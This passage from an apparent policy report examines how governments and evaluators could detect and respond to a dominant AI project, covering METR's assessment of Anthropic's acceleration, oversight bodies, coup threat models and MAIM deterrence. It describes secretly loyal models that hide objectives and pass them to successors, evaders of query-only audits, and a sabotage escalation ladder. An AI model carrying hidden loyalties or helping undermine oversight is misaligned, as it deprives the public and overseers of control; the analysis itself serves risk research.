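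METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, the rate had risen by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

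Epoch AI's public index had shown steady progress over the same period. The evaluators could see more because Anthropic gave them scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these, Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. The evaluators also used informal Slack polls, in which staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People judge their own productivity badly, but the figure had doubled in a few months. Assessors without access to Slack could miss a change like that.

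The study does not establish that Anthropic has a growing lead. If every frontier developer had doubled its pace, the time gaps between them might not have grown. If only Anthropic had doubled its pace, it would make two years of ordinary progress in one year, and a rival that started level would end the year 12 months behind.

Telling these cases apart would require the same study at every company, but the precautions that protect secrets make this difficult. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's embedded team may not share its work even with METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic withholds its architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies.

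The public must also take much of the evidence on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could disclose this and describe what was missing. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drove the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster.

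Even so, the evaluators could correct the impression given by Anthropic's report. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and called a higher figure plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. One of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

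### How independent the checkers are

METR took no money from Anthropic for the study but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. OpenAI and Goodfire have a closer relationship. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

A few people also cannot read everything a large company produces. When three researchers investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site and handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work often lacked key details or was wrong or overconfident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) questions how complete the investigation was for this reason. The magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI.

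Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. Bank examiners also work for a public authority, and the bank cannot choose or remove them.

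Formal auditors could bring more staff and a common standard, but a company that hires its own auditor can replace it with a more lenient one. A public register would make auditors easier to identify, and in 2025 California legislators considered a bill to create one, AB 1405. Registration would do little about the auditor's conflict of interest unless someone other than the company appointed the auditor or set the questions.

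Rival companies have the expertise to check one another, and *AI-enabled coups* suggests that AI systems from several projects could monitor one another in high-stakes settings. But this works only while the projects have similar capabilities, because if one becomes far more capable, its rivals' systems may be unable to detect what it is doing.

### Public bodies and the people who inform them

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can compel developers to answer questions and hand over documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model in Europe. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a secret state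 programme could fall entirely outside it. It is also uncertain how far the Act covers models used only inside a company.

National AI institutes have less power but can compare models from different companies and countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July. Within a week of its release, they found that it completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The institutes could test Kimi K3 so quickly because its developer had released it, but they usually cannot force a company to hand over a model it has not released.

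Intelligence agencies can look for foreign projects that no evaluator could visit, but they and the armed forces are also customers of AI companies. An agency that relies on a secret model has a reason to conceal it. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, American forces have reportedly used Claude in a raid in Venezuela and for targeting in Iran. Government contracts often forbid a company to keep records of how officials use its models, so the company cannot monitor that use.

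Legislatures could demand this information, but Forethought finds that they often lack the access and technical capacity to oversee classified work. It proposes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, should be better equipped to examine AI used for national security. Courts can order companies to produce records, usually after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A lawsuit can easily outlast the several-month leads that companies hold today.

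Whistleblowers may reveal what official channels miss. *AI-enabled coups* recommends secure ways to report and protection from retaliation as a failsafe. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a specific danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. Because the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, someone who reported only that a company was hiding a two-year lead might not be protected. Forethought also wants national security employees to be able to take their concerns to Congress.

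Legal protection may not be enough to make people speak. OpenAI fired three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak, who had been its technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Boise State Public Radio does not say why, and the three criticised OpenAI's evaluation programme only after they were fired. Whatever the reason, the firings may make their colleagues more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

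Information about another country's projects is even harder to obtain. According to Axios, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a dialogue on advanced AI, and Washington also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. Such a channel could help a government explain an accidental attack before the victim retaliated. But each government would choose what to report, and one whose own project was close to dominance would have little reason to mention it. Checking would require inspectors in both countries' data centres, as in *AI 2040*.

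### When the collector becomes the danger

If developers reported only to a government's executive branch, it would know which company to take over and when, but legislators and judges would not know that any company was worth taking over. *AI-enabled coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, explains how a small group might use advanced AI to seize a country. It identifies three risk factors: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

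Singular loyalty means that AI systems obey one leader and replace the people whose cooperation that leader would otherwise need. In 2024, South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which an automated army might not do. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says it might be legal under current law to program military robots simply to follow the head of state.

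Secret loyalty is harder to notice. The head of an AI company could have its models train their successors to covertly serve him, and each generation could pass the loyalty on until governments and armies were using disloyal models. In an experiment the report cites, researchers with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, but a team that could only query the model did not. An evaluator that uses a company's own models to analyse the evidence, as METR did at Anthropic, would have a further problem if those models were secretly loyal to the company. Nobody has found evidence of such loyalties in today's commercial models.

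Exclusive access means a few people have much better AI than everyone else for planning, hacking or designing weapons. A monopoly on information makes exclusive access easier, because people cannot demand access to a model they do not know about. Forethought notes that a recent executive order lets at least some parts of the US government use frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

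*AI-enabled coups* proposes spreading information, decisions and access among several bodies. Information too sensitive to publish should go to many of the project's employees, and to officials, legislators from every major party, AI institutes and independent auditors. Companies and governments should each be able to veto the most dangerous projects. Access would depend on the capability. For example, companies would share strategic planning tools widely, but several government bodies would closely control military tools.

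Research on coups gives another reason to tell many people at once. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that plotters succeed by convincing soldiers that everyone else has already accepted the new regime. A tenth of an army may win if the rest do not know what their colleagues think. Officials who were each warned in secret might hesitate in the same way, because none would know whether the others had been warned.

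The report also advises governments against merging frontier developers into one national project unless needed to reduce other risks. Outsiders would struggle to audit such a project, and the government and armed forces would have a single supplier. The authors acknowledge that a merger could slow a race and improve security. They also accept that a powerful leader might remove many of their safeguards, but expect that some people would seize power only if it were easy. They don't say how common such people are, so the report is better evidence of how a coup could happen than of how likely one is.

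### The case for one confidential recipient

The best argument for reporting to a single competent agency is that it could get comparable figures from every developer. It could also match different companies' records of attacks, which OpenAI and Hugging Face were slow to do in July. Few people have the necessary skills, and dividing them among five bodies might leave all five too weak. Confidential reporting also avoids telling close rivals that they are close. In the racing models, knowing this can make them less careful.

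Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely but makes it less likely that every recipient will suppress a warning. Suppose each body independently has a 5% chance a year of leaking the reports and a 20% chance of suppressing a warning. With three recipients instead of one, the chance of a leak rises from 5% to about 14%, and the chance that all of them suppress the warning falls from 20% to 0.8%. With ten, the chance of a leak rises to about 40%, while the chance that all of them suppress the warning falls by less than one more percentage point.

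These invented figures favour a small number of recipients, but only if the recipients are independent. If there is a 5% chance that one political leader controls them all, the chance of suppression cannot fall below 5%, however many recipients there are. An agency, a legislative committee with opposition members and an outside auditor are therefore much more useful together than three agencies under the same president.

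One agency could still do the technical work. It would collect the detailed records and send the comparison to the other two, which would have the right to inspect the records if they doubted it. The comparison would contain figures such as the gap between internal and public models, but no training methods. This arrangement would keep most of the advantages of a single agency. The agency would also have to send the comparison on a fixed date, since it could otherwise delay a warning indefinitely.

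### Project Glasswing

The release of Claude Mythos Preview is an example of a company alone deciding who gets a powerful model. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to partners including Apple, Amazon Web Services, Google and JPMorgan Chase so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had similar tools. A year earlier, *AI-enabled coups* had recommended a similar approach, in which the people who secure critical systems get cyber capabilities first.

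The partners included Google, a direct competitor, so at least one rival could judge the model for itself. But *AI-enabled coups* also called for several parties to monitor the defenders, who might exploit a weakness instead of repairing it. Anthropic chose the partners by its own criteria, and no law determined which organisations should be protected first. A company with worse intentions could have used the same freedom to give the model to its allies and leave its opponents vulnerable to attack.

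Private control did not last long. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models worldwide. Companies and public bodies in allied countries suddenly lost access.

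The department also authorised release to specific trusted partners, according to the title of a Mayer Brown update that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. The government had thus taken over the choice of partners, which Anthropic had made under Glasswing. A foreign institute that tracked Anthropic's progress by testing its models could have lost the ability to do so on the same day.

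## What others can do once a dangerous lead is visible

The fourth premise is that a warning about a dominant AI project is useful only if somebody who receives it can act before the project is too strong to stop. Possible responses range from asking for access to the leader's models to attacking its data centres, and each requires different information.

| Response | Who could use it | What they need to know first | What might make it fail |
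|---|---|---|---|
| Wider access to the leader's models | The leader's government, large customers | Which internal abilities are far ahead of the public ones | The leader can withdraw access |
| Legal limits or a pause | The government with authority over the project | Which activity to stop and where it happens | Foreign rivals keep going, or the state runs the project itself |
| A coalition of followers | Rival companies or states | How far ahead the leader is and what each member can add | Members distrust one another or accept offers from the leader |
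| A negotiated slowdown | The leader and its closest rivals | Each side's position and whether the others comply | One side cheats or expects to win |
| Sabotage | Rival states | Which project is dangerous and which buildings it uses | The attack fails, hits the wrong target or starts a war |

The mildest response is for other companies and governments to get access to the leader's best internal model, which they could use to defend their networks and speed up their own research. But their access would depend on the leader's goodwill, and on its government's, as the American licensing order of June 2026 showed.

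A government can also order a project under its authority to pause. Officials would need to know exactly what to forbid, since a ban on training new models would not stop a company from using a finished one for research. They would also need to know how close foreign rivals are. Chinese models usually trail American ones by about seven months, so an American pause of that length could erase the lead if China did not join. Barnett therefore thinks almost any lasting restraint requires international verification.

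In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that states would keep to a voluntary pause. The pause would begin when AI showed abilities such as hacking, but they expect armed forces to want those abilities. They also expect each side to suspect the other of continuing in secret. The three therefore want any agreement backed by the threat of force.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

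Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Just as the threat of retaliation deters a state from launching a nuclear attack, the threat that rivals would disable its AI project before it succeeded deters a state from trying to gain dominance through AI. The three believe the great powers are already in this position, since AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and sabotage.

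A state would begin with the least violent measures and go further if they failed:

1. It spies on a developer's messages, staff and buildings. At most companies, one unknown flaw in Slack or iPhone software would be enough.
2. It secretly steals model weights, corrupts training runs or makes chips fail more often.
3. It openly uses cyberattacks against data centres or the power plants that supply them.
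4. It attacks the same targets with conventional weapons.
5. It attacks many data centres, or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A developer would struggle to protect itself. Building a very large data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building one on the surface and could bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. An insider could still tamper with the training, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

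Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang most want to deter fully automated AI research. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.

The threat of sabotage works only if states can see their rivals' progress. An attacker must know that a project has automated its research and which data centre it uses, and a project that has not automated its research needs a way to prove it. MAIM's designers therefore want states to use the threat to demand inspections, so that nobody destroys a data centre that only serves customers. They suggest that an AI inspector could examine a site's code and reveal only whether the site was building a forbidden model, but they admit that this is speculative.

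Security measures that protect a developer's weights from theft also make the developer harder for rival states to monitor and stop, and those states may see the measures as a sign that the developer is preparing to dominate them.

It is also unclear whether the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed by a rival, so it has little to lose by continuing. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that a state that continued would have to spend heavily on defences, which would slow its research, and would face further escalation. That answer relies partly on threats beyond the AI project, and those threats also make war more likely.

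Sabotage could even create a dominant project. If two projects are level and one disables the other, the attacker gains the lead. The threat of sabotage is more stable if every state's project is equally vulnerable.

### False alarms and missed warnings

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that the United States and China cannot watch each other well enough for MAIM to be safe. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter just as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than the leading American ones.

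A breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to report it in time. They would have many developers to watch, since Arnold counts at least a dozen working on frontier models in the United States alone. He thinks Chinese developers are harder to infiltrate. Spying can also make matters worse, because an agent who learns how far a rival has got may be able to steal its methods too. A state that knows others are watching may spread false information to make its progress look slower.

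In Arnold's example of a false alarm, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud computing service. American officials who mistook this for a bid for dominance might sabotage a harmless project and provoke retaliation. If officials instead missed a powerful new Chinese model design, China might become dominant before they responded. Arnold fears that because missing a real threat would seem much worse than a false alarm, both states would be tempted to attack early, especially if each expected the other to.

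An invented example shows how strong the temptation to sabotage a rival could be. Suppose a state rates the harm from the rival's dominance at 100 and the harm from sabotage at 10, and that sabotage always works. Sabotage then looks worthwhile whenever the state puts the probability that the rival is about to become dominant above 10%, because the expected harm from waiting is greater than 10. If the state attacked at just over 10%, there would be an almost 90% chance that the rival had not been about to become dominant. If an inspection lowered the state's estimate to 2%, the state would have no reason to attack.

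Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks). They expect talks, inspections and a clear order of escalation to make mistakes rarer. They say that in most projections, getting from fully automated research to superintelligence takes months to years, which would leave time to disable a project. David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, thinks it could take only days or weeks.

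Hendrycks and Khoja are right that states would spy on one another and fear the worst even without MAIM, but this does not show that states can monitor one another's AI projects well enough to use MAIM safely. Inspections would help most, but states have not yet agreed to them. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to agree, so states would have to rely on that threat for a while with poor information.

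Arnold wants states to agree on clear thresholds for action. Hendrycks and Khoja consider precise thresholds useful but not essential. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be. A vague threshold makes it harder for a rival to stop just short of it, but officials have to spend time deciding whether the rival has crossed it.

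### When disclosure reassures and when it provokes

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the case for a US race to superintelligence also gives reasons against it. People who favor racing usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that other states know this. If both assumptions are true, a state about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack first. It might choose a limited cyberattack or conventional strike, expecting the leader not to start a nuclear war over it.

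Katzke and Futerman think a leader can avoid being attacked only if its rivals do not understand what superintelligence would mean, do not know how close the leader is, or still expect to win. Transparency would remove the protection of secrecy, though they doubt that a project of this size could stay secret anyway. Rivals would still expect to win only in a very close race, which would leave little time for safety. Theft creates a similar dilemma, because rivals can keep up by stealing from the leading project if it is open to spies, but may attack if it is secure.

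Whether disclosure reassures a rival or provokes it depends partly on how suddenly AI confers power. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, compare two cases. If AI improves gradually as a country spends more on it, a country that is behind has little reason to attack, because it can tolerate waiting. If a small lead can suddenly become decisive, attacking may look better than waiting. Pruet and colleagues think it is stabilising for a country to believe it has time to respond.

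A report that the leader is four months ahead and advancing steadily would probably calm its rivals, but an equally accurate report that it has just automated its research might alarm them. Better information can also be dangerous because a state that learns of weaknesses in a rival's defences may become confident of winning a war.

The leader could accompany worrying news with evidence that it will not abuse its position. *Demonstrating Restraint* explores how the United States might do this, and suggests that even modestly increasing its adversaries' confidence might prevent a war. But it is hard to believe a country's promise about how it will behave once nobody can resist it. Hendrycks and Khoja think Russia, for example, would take no comfort from American assurances. Disclosure is more convincing if it comes with limits that inspectors can check now.

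Katzke and Futerman would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and they argue that imperfect inspections could be enough to prevent it. In their example, two states get 10 points each if both hold back and 1 each if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *q* is the probability that the other state will hold back, holding back is worth an average of 10*q* points and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is therefore better if *q* is above about 11%.

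This result depends on the reward for racing alone being small. If a lone racer got 12 points, each state would do better by racing whatever the other did, even if an inspection showed that the other was holding back. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that countries are more likely to speed up when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. Cooperation becomes more stable as the perceived risks grow. If governments did not believe that racing was very dangerous, a slowdown would need penalties as well as inspections.

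Inspections also pose a security risk that makes arms control rare, according to research that Katzke and Futerman cite. They must reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that they weaken its security. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That is doubtful for automated research, which can use the same chips that serve customers.

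### How much time a warning leaves

Suppose a developer reports every 90 days. If a breakthrough is equally likely on any day, it will be 45 days old on average when the next report arrives. If analysts then need 30 days to work out what the report means, and the government another 60 to act, it responds 135 days after the breakthrough on average.

Suppose also that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 120 days. By the time the government responds, 135 days after the breakthrough, this length has grown by a factor of 2^(135/120), or about 2.2. If the breakthrough came just after a report, the response would take 180 days and the factor would be about 2.8.

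The table shows two ways to speed this up. Continuous reporting removes the wait for a report. With agreed thresholds, analysts only need to check whether a figure has passed a limit, and officials have already decided what to do if it has. The table is based on the assumption that agreed thresholds cut analysis to 7 days and action to 14 days.

| Arrangement | Average age of the report | Analysis | Action | Total | Growth in task length |
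|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Quarterly reports | 45 days | 30 days | 60 days | 135 days | 2.2 times |
| Continuous reporting | 0 days | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days | 1.7 times |
| Quarterly reports with agreed thresholds | 45 days | 7 days | 14 days | 66 days | 1.5 times |
| Continuous reporting with agreed thresholds | 0 days | 7 days | 14 days | 21 days | 1.1 times |

On these figures, agreeing in advance what to do saves more time than getting the information sooner. A regulator and developers might agree, for instance, that if AI did more than half of a company's research without supervision, the company would stop training new models until inspectors had visited. Choosing the threshold is difficult because, as Barnett points out, test results are hard to translate into a level of risk. A badly chosen threshold would either stop harmless work or miss a dangerous lead.

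These delays matter far more if research accelerates. At ten times the normal speed, a project would make about 3.7 years of normal progress in 135 days and about seven months' worth in 21 days. Governments could probably respond in time to an acceleration that lasted a year or more. If Abecassis is right that it could end within days or weeks, even the fastest arrangement in the table might be too slow, and governments would have to act on earlier signs.

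### Why the followers may fail to combine

Followers could in principle pool their resources to overtake the leader or put pressure on it. If the leader had 40% of the world's AI compute and three followers had 20% each, the followers together would have 60%. But if the leader persuaded one of them to change sides by offering access to its best model, those two would have 60% instead. Each follower might want to accept such an offer before another did.

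Followers may also leave the work to one another. Suppose five states could put pressure on the leader by refusing to buy its AI. Each state that joined would lose 10, but the reduced danger of dominance would give all five a gain of 5 each. If all five joined, each would gain 25 and lose 10. But any one of them would be better off staying out, because by joining it would lose 10 and gain only 5. Abraham and colleagues describe a similar conflict between individual and common interests among those racing to build advanced AI.

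A joint research project would have further problems. The members would have to show one another their algorithmic secrets, and any of them might later leave and become the next leader. Their discoveries might also overlap. Three followers with 300 secret ideas each would have 900 together if no two were the same, but only 600 if all three had discovered the same 150. Companies might need an exemption from competition law before they could coordinate.

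Even willing partners would need time to get their chips working on a common task. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how long it takes for computing capacity to become available after a government decides to use it for a national purpose. A coalition could use the same measure to judge whether it would be ready in time.

Followers may want different things. Rival companies might want access to the leader's model, while a nuclear power might want the project to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of sabotaging the leader or stealing its models. Barnett thinks any agreement between the United States and China would depend on each country bringing in its allies, which would be harder if more states stopped siding clearly with either.

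States that cannot catch up might instead make themselves harder to overpower. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making AI systems and their supporting infrastructure more resilient. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances as an alternative to threats of preventive war. States can start on this without knowing exactly how far ahead the leader is, but they would have to finish before it gains a decisive strategic advantage, which by definition would let it overcome their defences.

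### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Governments might be unable to act even on a clear warning. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett examines a plan in which states would ban training runs above a certain amount of compute, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that could undermine the ban. He lists 15 developments that could make the plan costly or impossible, and considers five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible.

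Governments could hardly undo some developments, such as better algorithms. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and the compute needed falls threefold each year, the same training would take about 1,200 chips in four years. If the compute needed fell 60-fold a year, the top of the range Barnett cites, it would take about 1,700 chips after one year. Developers might also learn to spread a training run over many small clusters that nobody monitors. Governments would then have to inspect far more places to enforce the same ban.

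A ban on training also comes too late once a dangerous model exists. Developers make many copies of a model during training, and Barnett knows of no way to prove to other states that a company has deleted them all. If the model could automate research, governments would have to monitor every cluster that could run it, including quite small ones. A pause would be much easier to enforce before the leader had such a model.

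The political obstacles may grow too. Voters might oppose limits on AI systems they use every day, and so might investors who have paid for data centres expecting progress to continue. AI companies could lobby against restrictions and use their models to influence public opinion. A war between the United States and China could make negotiations impossible just as each country became more eager for a decisive advantage.

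Since nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, Barnett recommends preparing now. New AI chips would carry tamper-resistant devices that report the chips' location and cannot be switched off. Small buyers would rent computing time instead of owning chips, and inspectors might work permanently at AI companies, as they do at American nuclear plants. The United States and China could begin by telling each other where their major data centres are and what their internal models can do.

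These measures would make a pause easier to enforce and shorten the delay between a warning and a response. But keeping chips in a few large data centres also leaves a few owners in control of them. A safeguard against dominance would therefore have to give the inspectors power over those owners, including any government that ran a data centre.
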